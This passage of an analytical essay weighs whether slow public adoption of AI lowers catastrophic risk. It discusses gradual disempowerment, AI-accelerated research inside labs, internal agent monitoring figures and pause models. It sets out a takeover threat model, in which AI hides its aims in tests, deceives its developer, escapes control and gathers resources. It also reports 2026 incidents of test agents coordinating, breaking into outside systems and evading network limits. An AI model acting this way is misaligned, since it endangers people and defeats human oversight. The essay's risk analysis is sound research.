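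Protecting people in one system can also make them more vulnerable in another. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. This solves the immediate problem of poverty, but citizens now depend on the government for their living and it no longer depends on them for taxes, much like the government of an oil state. A state that protects people from manipulative AI by controlling what AI may say to them also gains power over what they believe. Giving voters more direct power over the state would guard against that, but it would also make it easier for anyone who could manipulate voters to steer the state.

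Finally, all three systems are under pressure to use AI at the same time, even if nobody is plotting against humanity. Companies want profits, states fear their rivals, and individuals want help or companionship.

Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect rules that limit AI to work mostly as "stopgaps". A rule that protects human influence usually costs something, and the more it costs, the more people gain by getting around it. If only some countries accept the cost, the countries whose people have the least influence could end up with the strongest economies. The handicap in the arithmetic above would not stay fixed, because AI-led firms would spend part of their growing wealth on reducing it.

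Kulveit and colleagues are most convincing on why human influence depends on humans being needed. Their argument is weaker on how quickly people would lose that influence and whether the loss would be permanent. They give no growth rates, and their claim that the loss would be effectively irreversible requires every check to fail, or at least to fail before people react. They do not regard this outcome as certain, since they also think people can still intervene.

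### Would people just let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička criticises Kulveit and colleagues, along with a related scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that every feedback loop in their scenarios makes the danger worse. He calls this technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society merely adapts.

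Jedlička stresses that people react to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. If enough customers think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Similarly, the expectation of powerful AI could cause strikes, new political parties, bans or violence before powerful AI exists. He calls such an upheaval a "social singularity". He also expects countries to take different paths and people to push back when they feel that something threatens their freedom, a tendency called reactance.

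If he is right, the handicap would grow with AI's advantage, and if both doubled each year, AI would never overcome the handicap. Jedlička therefore disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues mainly about whether resistance strengthens or weakens as AI-led firms become richer. So far, opposition has not kept pace with the use of AI, though it might if job losses became sudden and large, as they were for the farm labourers of 1830.

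Jedlička is not entirely fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice the danger and act together, and give reasons why this might fail. But he is right that these reasons don't show that resistance will fail every time, in every country, for decades. His own argument, however, doesn't show that resistance would make people safer. A violent social conflict over AI could end in a sensible treaty, a civil war or a dictatorship. His paper is a reason to put less probability on a smooth slide into disempowerment and more on outcomes that are harder to foresee, some of which are also catastrophic.

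*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, proposes a type of human-owned corporation for AI agents and considers the objection that this would speed up gradual disempowerment. It answers that the profits from automation have to go somewhere, and that people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. That is true at first, but Kulveit and colleagues worry about a later stage, when elections still take place even though the government no longer needs the voters.

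People could also lose a market without permanently losing control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way of ever regaining it. Humans often delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules. Even if AI-led firms had 99 per cent of every market, people would still pass Butler's test if they could break those firms up or shut them down. That would depend on who runs the power stations, the courts and the army by then, and market share is weak evidence of who does.

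### When competition does not win

Caution is a competitive disadvantage only when some rival is free to ignore it, so a rule that binds every competitor removes the disadvantage. If all banks must have a person examine each large loan, none of them loses business to a bank that skips the step. Hendrycks accepts this and says that global coordination could prevent the competition that natural selection depends on, although he calls coordination on that scale unprecedented.

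A rule that doesn't cover every country can still delay displacement. Suppose countries with 95 per cent of the world economy restrict AI and the rest do not. If the unrestricted countries' economies grow 10 percentage points a year faster, they will take 29 years to make up half of the world economy. If they grow 50 points faster, they will take six. The restricting countries could reduce that advantage by refusing to sell chips or chip-making machines, which are much easier to control than software because few companies make them. But even a rule that covers every country achieves little if people can comply just by providing a signature.

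Restraint also survives where customers pay specifically for a human to do the work, as with live music. In such a market, g is negative for AI-led firms, so they shrink. Voters might likewise reject a party that promised to let AI govern, but they might still elect a human politician who followed AI advice on every question.

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) distinguishes two ways of being outcompeted. A group can lose its resources to rivals until it dies out, or it can keep its numbers while its share of the world's wealth shrinks. Firms usually die out, since a company that loses its customers closes, but states often survive with a smaller share. From the 1630s Japan's rulers barred most foreign trade and travel, and the policy lasted more than two centuries while other countries industrialised. It ended soon after American warships arrived in 1853. A country that limits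 AI might hold out in a similar way, but only while stronger countries could not reach it or did not want anything it had.

Bostrom's paper describes a future in which people can copy their minds onto computers. Some of these minds save effort by buying skills such as arithmetic, language and eventually decisions about their own lives. Others prefer to do these things themselves and lose out to the more efficient minds. The process could end in a rich and complex civilisation with nobody conscious left to enjoy it. Bostrom doesn't predict this outcome, but uses it to argue that evolution won't necessarily lead to good results, even if it has served us well so far.

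He argues that if the default course of evolution is bad, the only way to avoid disaster in the long run is a singleton, a world order with a single independent decision-making power at the top. A singleton can show restraint because it has no rival to outgrow it. It could ban AI from certain roles for a thousand years and lose only the wealth that AI would have produced.

A singleton could make a terrible mistake with nobody outside to correct it. A dictator who seized power with the help of AI could create a singleton, and so could an AI system that took over by itself. Neither would need to preserve human influence. Bostrom says a singleton doesn't have to be a world government, so a treaty organisation that could overrule every state on AI might be enough. Even that would require the leading powers to give up a military advantage while each suspected the others of cheating, and they would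 have to agree before one of them was far enough ahead to refuse.

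## Finding the dangers that delay in society does not touch

Competition removes delay only where firms and states have to adopt AI to gain from it. Some dangers could arise before anyone outside an AI company adopts AI. Even if every hospital, court and bank refused AI for twenty years, a developer could use its own systems to build better ones and lose control of one of them.

### Research that needs no customers

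Internal deployment is an AI developer's own use of its systems, including for AI research. It avoids most of the speed limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, because the company needs no licence or procurement committee and its staff already know the tools. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart of its median researcher's daily spending on coding agents, which rose from close to zero in February 2026 to about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. He guesses that the last jump came when staff got the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, they changed how they worked within weeks, before any customer could buy the model. By comparison, the share of US firms using AI at all rose by about 8 percentage points over a year.

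Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, all of them self-reported. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company rates its AI research and development on a scale from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL4, AI "leads", which means it completes most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. AI at least collaborated on over 90 per cent of the work, and none reached AL5.

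People still supervise AI agents, but they see very little of what the agents do. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action first, and in August it blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these, or one in 2,000, reach a human.

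### How much faster the research goes

AI can take over a quarter of a company's research without speeding it up much, if that quarter is the easy part. In August, Anthropic publicly reported a significant speedup from AI that had not yet reached twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says a private version of the same report put the central estimate just below twofold and called a higher figure plausible. Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 still found no sustained twofold acceleration, though *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) says it estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times.

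METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, followed with an outside estimate on 5 November in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It had spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main result, that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

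The interval understates the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

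CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. If Anthropic's rate of progress rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI supplied 80 per cent of the increase, the rate would have reached about 1.2 without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train a model) was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important stages of training.

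Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details would show other developers how to go faster. METR took no payment from Anthropic and had criticised the company before. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its findings about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey. These are reasons to trust the new assessment more than a company's own claim, but it is still less trustworthy than a result that anyone could reproduce.

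Much of the acceleration appears only in models that Anthropic has not released. It finished training three of them between July and October 2026. A regulator who studied only the models on sale, or the number of firms using them, would miss those three.

### Whether the acceleration could sustain itself

Doubling the pace of research once is different from a pace that keeps rising. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if developers added no more researchers or chips. Better AI helps to find more efficient training methods, and those methods produce better AI. In their model, this loop sustains an acceleration if

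(return to research) × (gain in research effort from better AI) × (gain in AI from better methods) > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because the efficiency of training methods and the effort spent on them have each roughly tripled every year. They measure AI in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and estimate that a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency is worth about 6.5 points. The middle term must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point must raise research effort by more than about 15 per cent.

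To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower in early 2025, when there was little proof that AI helped engineers. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity. That is about 9 per cent a point (4^(1/16) = 1.09), well below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high.

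But an average since early 2025 can hide a recent rise. METR's informal polls found that staff using Anthropic's best internal model felt about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. At 15 per cent a point, a five-point improvement doubles productivity (1.15^5 = 2.01). The latest step would therefore be above the threshold only if the newer model is less than five points better than Mythos 5.

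The polls can't settle this. Reuters' *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* notes that METR itself considers them unreliable. Staff report feeling 12 times as productive, but models are improving only 1.9 times as fast. Staff may be exaggerating, or other parts of the work may be slowing them down. By Amdahl's law, making about half of a job 12 times as fast and leaving the rest unchanged makes the whole job 1.9 times as fast.

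Deciding what to try may be the slow half. Claude Mythos Preview chose a better next step than the human researcher in 64 per cent of 129 test cases, but Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic had picked those cases because the human's choice left room for improvement. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an autonomous agent to an orchard robot that picks only the low fruit. A METR experiment fits this comparison. According to The Decoder, people working on a public contest to train a small language model faster needed roughly $2,500 worth of labour for each 1 per cent gain. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each, enough to pay people for a gain of about 4 per cent, but the models made only small contributions.

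METR nevertheless found no significant bottleneck likely to stop progress at Anthropic in the next twelve months, though its view changed several times as it saw more data. Two of the economics paper's nine authors also wrote in a METR note (2026) that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The evidence supports a faster pace today but does not settle whether faster progress will cause further acceleration.

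Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility that AI progress might speed up only on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics, and make little difference to the wider economy. Breaking into a computer is also such a task, because the attempt either works or fails. If progress is this uneven, Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about slow diffusion, and a developer could still have a system with alarming abilities.

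### How slow adoption reaches the laboratory

Society's slowness can still affect research inside AI companies, through money, chips and electricity. Cunningham and colleagues think even small obstacles to selling AI would slow revenue growth, and therefore the growth of computing power. They cite at least 20 US data-centre projects that local opposition stopped in the first three months of 2026. But AI companies get much of their money from investors, who may keep funding them for years while customers hesitate.

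Slow adoption could even help the research. A chip serving customers can't also run experiments, so a developer with fewer customers has more chips to spare until it runs short of money. The think tank IFP proposes using this trade-off by giving companies incentives, if automated research crosses a danger threshold, to move computing power and staff from it into either safety work or spreading existing AI more widely. Under that policy, spreading AI faster would slow the more dangerous activity.

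### The argument for a sudden takeover

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, published *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* on his blog Cold Takes in 2022. In it he asked whether AI systems could overpower humanity if they tried, leaving aside why they would try. He assumed that they were no smarter than people but could do anything a person can do remotely with a computer.

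Training an AI system takes far more computing than running it. On his figures, training takes 10^30 operations and running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. The same amount of computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. It could also run 300 million copies for one year, equal to about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent more computers.

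Karnofsky expects such systems to behave well while they are weak. Meanwhile, they would recruit human allies or deceive the company that runs them to try to find computers that people could not switch off. From there they could build up enough resources to win. He thinks there would probably be warning signs, but compares the situation to a revolution, in which people very quickly start fighting once they see that they might succeed.

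In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a more pessimistic case about AI far more capable than people. They argue that developers train AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece, so they can't reliably choose what the systems will aim for. Engineers usually make a technology safe by learning from its failures, but if a system were able to defeat everyone, nobody would survive its first serious failure to learn from it.

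If either argument is right, public reluctance would come too late. People demand bans and go on strike after they see harm, and a system waiting for a good chance to act would avoid causing visible harm until then.

### Testing the steps

Even if running a copy cost a hundred times more than Karnofsky assumed, there would still be 3 million copies. The weaker part of his case is the assumption that they would share an aim and pursue it together. Copies of one model have the same training, but a secret plan would have to survive retraining, constant monitoring and investigators who try to get one copy to expose the others. Yudkowsky and Soares offer a reason to expect unwanted aims, but those aims might differ from one system to another.

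AIs would also find it hard to get beyond the reach of an off switch if people were looking for signs of it, because large amounts of computing use a lot of electricity and leave bills. Karnofsky replies that the activity could look like an ordinary firm renting servers. That is plausible for a small operation, but less so for one running millions of copies.

The need for human labour is a more serious obstacle. Until robots could replace them, power-station crews and chip engineers could in principle stop work, as German workers did against the Kapp putsch in 1920. But the German workers knew that a coup had happened, and their government had called the strike. Electricians whose pay still arrived and whose orders still came from the usual manager might not know there was anything to resist. If enough of them found out while the system still needed them, people might still take back control.

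Slow adoption has a different effect at each step.

| Step towards a takeover | Would slow adoption make it harder? |
|---|---|
| A developer trains a capable system with dangerous aims | Hardly, unless the developer runs short of money |
| The system hides those aims in tests | No |
| It escapes the developer's control | No |
| It gains money, computers and human helpers | Partly |
| It takes over weapons, power grids or government systems | Yes, where no AI is in place |
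| It replaces the human workers it depends on | Yes, if robots are rare |

Karnofsky thinks slow adoption could make one of these steps easier. If people deliberately ran very few AI systems, a single escaped system could copy itself onto computers all over the world, with few other AIs competing for them. He quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who describes this as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". This is a reason to guard large stocks of computing power, but it does not show that handing power grids to AI would be safer.

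### What happened in 2026

Several AI systems reached outside computers without permission during 2026. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. In September, according to Press Trust of India, an OpenAI agent got past network restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot.

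Hugging Face had not bought these agents, approved them or connected them to its records. Its customers' preference for human staff, its procurement rules and its views on AI made no difference. The incidents are therefore direct evidence that AI can affect an organisation that never chose to adopt it.

They are much weaker evidence of an approaching takeover. METR judged that the agents in July were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them. Breaking rules to do that is a serious problem, but it is far from planning to rule people. But Karnofsky had to assume that large numbers of AI systems could coordinate, and here hundreds of them did so without anyone asking them to.

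### The reply from deployment

People who locate the risk in deployment can reply that an AI system can't do anything in the world without computers, network connections, money or people, and that institutions decide who gets these. The agents in July could act only because OpenAI had given them tools and a great deal of computing power. Incidents also make institutions stricter. OpenAI paused training, for example, and in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary links the pause to the attack on Hugging Face. Clark describes a statement in which some 1,337 employees of AI companies asked for more, urging the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research.

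The reply is right that somebody gave the agents their access. It was the developer, which had the most to gain from running them, and the victims had no veto. Many separate approvals slow AI in a hospital, but inside an AI company the decision belongs to a single management that is in a race.

The events of 2026 support the doubters on automated research. Anthropic's research sped up while most American firms still made little or no use of AI, and the company finished training three new models in the months around its chief executive's appeal for a slower pace. Slow adoption by the public did not prevent any of this. The other side's strongest remaining point is that people still set the direction of the research and could stop it, as OpenAI's pauses showed.

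The evidence on sudden takeover is more evenly balanced. Warnings came while the harm was still limited, and developers reacted within weeks, as defenders of deployment would predict. However, the warnings came from systems that did little to stay hidden for long, while the takeover argument is about systems that would. Catching the former is weak evidence that developers would catch a system that was trying to stay hidden.

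A better guide would be how long developers take to notice that their own systems have acted without authorisation. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, nine days after it began and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. If developers come to notice such actions within minutes, even as the agents become more capable, the case for trusting institutions to control access will be much stronger.

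## Working out how much a delay lowers the risk

An assessor who expects society to delay AI by three years still has to estimate how much that delay changes the risk. The calculation is short, but nobody has measured its inputs, so all the inputs below are illustrative.

### From years to percentages

Suppose people complete the safeguards that would prevent a catastrophe at a constant rate of λ per year. If λ is 0.1, they need ten years on average. A delay of D years multiplies the chance that the safeguards are still missing by e^(−λD). For a three-year delay, this factor is 0.74 if λ is 0.1, but if λ is 0.02 it is 0.94 and nearly all the danger remains.

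This reduction applies only to risk that depends on society adopting AI. If half the risk comes from systems inside AI companies, slow adoption reduces only the other half. The total risk is then multiplied by 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.74 = 0.87, so a risk of 20 per cent falls to about 17.4 per cent.

A delay can also add risk. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that safe superhuman AI could reduce most other risks, so postponing it would leave people exposed for longer to threats such as engineered diseases. If this adds 1 per cent a year, the total returns to about 20 per cent and the three-year delay hasn't lowered the risk. An assessor should count only danger that the delay creates or that earlier AI would have removed, which excludes a war that is equally likely either way.

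The table starts from a 20 per cent risk and a three-year delay, with half the risk bypassing society.

| λ | Chance that safeguards are missing is multiplied by | Risk after the delay | Risk if the delay adds 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% | 22.4% |
| 0.02 | 0.94 | 19.4% | 21.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 17.4% | 19.9% |
| 0.3 | 0.41 | 14.1% | 16.6% |
| 1 | 0.05 | 10.5% | 13.2% |

The last column assumes an added danger of 1 per cent a year, and there the delay breaks even when λ is about 0.09. But 1 per cent a year is a lot. If the added danger were 0.1 per cent, a λ of 0.01 would be enough to make the delay worthwhile.

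λ will also differ between the two dangers. Against gradual disempowerment, the safeguards are mostly laws and institutions, which voters and officials can work on while adoption is slow. Against sudden takeover they are mostly technical, and a hospital's reluctance to buy software does nothing to produce them.

### The same year, used differently

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its computing power between serving customers, making AI more capable and researching safety. The scenario comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the last stage of development takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A 12-month pause at the start lowers that to 40 per cent.

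Gan adds up the danger in each month to get a total, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A probability of 75 per cent corresponds to an H of 1.386. Each month of safety research at the usual level cuts all later danger by 8.3 per cent, so twelve months of research multiply that danger by 0.356, reducing it from 1.386 to 0.493. The danger during the wait adds only 0.018, because the systems are still fairly weak at that point. The new H is therefore 0.511, which corresponds to a 40 per cent probability of catastrophe.

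Gan chose the 8.3 per cent to reproduce the 40 per cent, which was the AI Futures Project's own judgement, and says that the numbers are not estimates, so they are not evidence that a pause would work this well. The numbers imply a λ of about 1, ten times the more hopeful figure in the first example. If safety research were a tenth as productive, the same formula shows that the pause would lower the risk only from 75 per cent to 72.

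The model is more useful for comparing ways to use the year. The next table applies Gan's formulas to the same 12-month pause, assuming that development then resumes its previous course.

| Use of computing power during the pause | Later danger is multiplied by | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All of it serves customers | 0.60 | 57% |
| Safety research keeps its usual 5% share | 0.36 | 40% |
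| Safety research also gets the 50% that went to capability | 0.11 | 15% |

Even in the table's first row, the developer has stopped making its AI more capable. When hospitals and banks are slow to buy AI, developers can keep making it more capable, and they may use the spare chips to do so faster. Accidental delay could therefore improve safety less than the weakest pause in the table.

### The case for slowing on purpose

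For years, people who feared AI mostly dismissed the idea of slowing it deliberately. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argued that they had given up too early. She thought that even huge efforts might delay AI by only a couple of years, but that this could still be very valuable. Safety research and policy work would continue during the delay, relations between governments might improve, and public opinion can shift within weeks, as it did in February 2020. She also suspected that people tended to treat any finite delay as worthless because it can't last for ever.

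The usual objection to delay is that a rival would build powerful AI first. Grace tested this objection with a simple game. Two sides each have ten units of wealth, and building powerful AI costs one unit. If either side builds it, there is a 50 per cent chance that both sides lose everything. If they survive and only one side built it, that side takes the other's ten units. The table shows one side's average gain or loss.

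| | The other side builds | The other side holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −6 | −1 |
| Hold back | −10 | 0 |

With these stakes, if the chance of disaster is between 45 and 90 per cent, each side does best by copying the other, so mutual restraint is stable if both expect it. Below 45 per cent, each side should build regardless of what the other does, and above 90 per cent neither should build. Grace made up the stakes, so the exact thresholds aren't meaningful, but the example shows why two governments with different estimates of the risk could find it hard to agree. A government that puts the risk at 10 per cent will see an arms race, even if the other puts it at 60 per cent and sees a reason to negotiate.

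Others agree that extra time is valuable but think its value depends on when it comes. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because nobody could answer "what would you do with the extra time?" Models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, so an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

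*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) puts the best moment for a pause later still. Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest in the weeks and months after general human-level AI exists, when researchers can test the real system. Progress would stay fast for perhaps another year and then slow down. In many of his scenarios, it is best to reach human-level AI quickly and then pause briefly before releasing it widely.

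Gan's scenario suggests that pausing so late is dangerous. Just operating the first system carries a risk of about 0.2 per cent a month, but operating the last one, after development at full speed, carries about 45 per cent. A late pause is therefore safe only if the developer can contain the system while studying it, and the agents that broke out of their tests in 2026 are a reason to doubt that it can.

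Slow adoption resembles Bostrom's late pause in that the system already exists, researchers can study it, and few people depend on it yet. This is probably the best argument for valuing accidental delay, but it applies only to systems whose danger comes from wide use.

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* can also mislead an assessor, because it is about when to launch rather than how large the risk is. He considers only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average, and supposes that successful AI would extend this to 1,400. Launching at once would then raise their life expectancy unless the chance of annihilation exceeded 97 per cent (1 − 40/1,400). He notes that his earlier work found very long delays could be justified for the sake of future generations. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, finds the paper's support for acceleration abhorrent. A critic in the LessWrong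 discussion of the paper expects people to quote the calculation as a case for haste, although it assumes away nearly every moral and practical problem.

### How much delay the current proposals would buy

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He instead proposes a speed limit that would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors.

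Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes the idea but thinks it far too weak. The AI Futures Project, where he works, modelled each measure and gives these median delays:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait for every improved model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
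| 14 days' wait, Anthropic's voluntary experiment, if it continued throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

According to the same model, postponing a large training run by six weeks while other research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Even so, the length of an announced pause is a poor guide to the delay it causes.

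These measures act inside AI companies, so they could affect the whole risk. A two-month delay would lower a 20 per cent risk to 19.7 per cent if λ is 0.1, and to 16.9 per cent if λ is 1. Much of the disagreement between Amodei and Lifland is about the value of λ. Amodei expects a year or two of work on alignment to achieve a lot. Lifland doubts that anyone is that close to knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe, and wants many years for the work, which would require a deal with China because the American lead is much shorter.

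### How delay can do harm

Campaigns for caution about AI may mostly restrain the United States and the companies already inclined to listen, leaving those who ignore the campaigns to shape the future. Grace repeats this objection from the blogger Scott Alexander and replies that countries often adopt similar restrictions without a treaty, and that nobody needs to plan as if only Americans could act. Her reply is reasonable for technologies that frighten everyone, but weaker for AI, which many governments regard mainly as a source of wealth and power.

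Defenders can also be slower than attackers. Suppose criminals need two days to exploit a newly published flaw in hospital software, and the hospital needs 60 days to approve the repair. Patients' records are exposed for 58 days. If a new rule adds a 30-day review of any repair written by AI, the exposure rises to 88 days, because the rule doesn't slow the criminals.

A delay could also be dangerous if capability builds up during it and then arrives all at once. McAleese calls one version of this a hardware overhang, in which computing power grows faster than its use. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. If a developer stopped for a year and then gave research the same share of its chips as before, it could finish work that would have taken 18 months without the pause in about 11. The year's pause would therefore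 delay the result by only about five months, and it would shorten the most dangerous period, leaving less time to react. Gan proposes keeping development at its old pace after the pause and using the spare computing power for safety research.

A similar surge could happen in society. If courts and banks resist AI for ten years and then adopt it within one, they skip the stage in which people learn from small failures what to fix. Grace lists smoother progress as one reason going fast now might be safer, although she thinks the argument could go either way.

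Quiet years can also make people complacent. A minister who has heard warnings for a decade and seen no disaster may cut the budget for safeguards, which lowers λ during the delay that was supposed to make use of it. Better safeguards can also encourage risk-taking. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* warns that selfish actors who value their own survival may accept larger gambles than would be rational for humanity, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the risk. A company that would refuse to launch a system at 30 per cent risk might launch it at 10 per cent, even though waiting would lower the risk further.

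### Mistakes in estimating the effect

The easiest mistake is to count one delay twice. A union contract that requires doctors' consent can appear in an estimate both as institutional delay and as organised resistance. Separate delays can also overlap. If licensing takes three years and talks with the union take the same three years, the total is three years, not six. With λ at 0.1, counting six years would make the factor 0.55 instead of 0.74. The assessor can catch the error by removing one source of delay from the estimate and checking whether anything would then happen sooner. If not, that source adds no delay of its own.

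Some estimates rely on people doing what they say in surveys. An estimate does this when it uses a polling percentage, unchanged, as the share of jobs or decisions that will stay human. In a survey, Americans didn't support automating 42 per cent of occupations even if AI were better and cheaper, but that doesn't mean they would pay to keep people in all of them.

Slow adoption is also easy to mistake for slow progress in AI itself. A Census Bureau report that few firms use chatbots is not a reason to expect dangerous AI later, because the bureau's figures don't cover what developers run in their own data centres.

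A slow change can still be hard to reverse. People who assume otherwise usually estimate how long the handover to AI will take but not how long it would take to go back. A hospital could gather some evidence by running one ward without its diagnostic system for a weekend each year, with the system on standby in case a patient was in danger, and recording how many cases the doctors could handle. If the number kept falling, going back would be getting harder, however slowly the hospital had adopted AI.

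### Making the delay dependable

Most of the current delay is accidental and could disappear when a product improves or a contract expires. The proposals below would replace some of it with delay that people choose and can check.

#### Rules for every competitor

Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI systems may own or trade, and taxing AI revenue progressively. Some of the tax would pay to keep people working in key sectors. The researchers doubt that such rules would survive competition without an international agreement.

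In autumn 2026, the leading countries looked unlikely to agree on a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected Amodei's call for one, and that China's Global Times described the call as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

Rules also have to concern something an inspector can observe. Gan distinguishes rules that fix how developers use computing power from rules that cap the risk itself. Under the first kind, the dates are predictable but the risk depends on how productive safety research turns out to be. A cap limits the risk but makes the dates unpredictable, because a developer must wait until it can comply. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, since judging whether a particular model is safe enough leads to endless dispute. But a company could evade that cap by relabelling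 capabilities research as safety research.

#### Measures of human influence

Kulveit and colleagues want statisticians to track AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much money AI systems spend unsupervised. They would also track the complexity of laws, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand them.

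It is difficult to tell help from replacement, which they list as an open question. If a director signs a plan that AI wrote, a survey may count it as a human decision. Once such figures affect taxes or licences, firms will have a reason to collect signatures. Testing what people can do without the system, or whether they notice planted errors, would cost more than counting decisions but would be harder to fake.

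#### Roles reserved for people

A law could reserve some posts for people, such as judges, military commanders and the operators who can cut off a data centre's power. This would protect human influence only if the people in those posts can still judge for themselves. The law might therefore require them to decide a tenth of their cases without AI, and so give up a tenth of AI's benefit. Kulveit and colleagues would also require AI systems and their output to meet a high standard for how well people can understand them.

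One objection to reserving roles for humans is that the work will be slower and sometimes worse. If AI diagnoses a disease more accurately than doctors do, some patients will suffer because a doctor diagnosed them instead. Such harm is easier to justify for a few posts whose holders have the power to change course than for every job the public would like humans to keep.

Kulveit and colleagues also suggest AI delegates that would represent people's interests at machine speed. A tenant could have one that negotiates with a landlord's AI. Delegates might preserve people's influence in a fast economy, but people would also be handing more decisions to AI, and someone who can't follow the negotiation can't easily tell whether the delegate is acting in their interest.

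#### Triggers set in advance

People can agree on what evidence would lead them to slow or stop their use of AI, before money and habit make stopping harder. Bostrom's model supports this approach, because a plan that responds to test results does better in it than any fixed launch date when the tests can reveal something about the danger. But the tests in his model are so crude that a system with a constant 20 per cent risk of catastrophe would pass three in a row about half the time.

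A badly chosen threshold can also make the risk seem lower than it is. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a cap of 1 per cent existential risk per company per month. If three companies stayed at that limit for a year, the total risk would be about 30 per cent (1 − 0.99^36). A much stricter cap might be impossible to keep. In Gan's scenario, even meeting a ceiling of roughly 1.6 per cent per company per month requires making the final system 57 times less dangerous. That would take at least 17 months with all computing power devoted to safety research, and longer if the research is less productive than he assumes. A government that promised both this ceiling and a delay of no more than a year might have to break one of those promises.

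The developer would also be under pressure to reinterpret the evidence when the trigger was met. Bostrom notes that the value of testing depends on whether decision-makers are willing and able to change their plans in response to the results. A trigger is therefore more dependable if an outside body can enforce it without the developer's consent and has rehearsed doing so.
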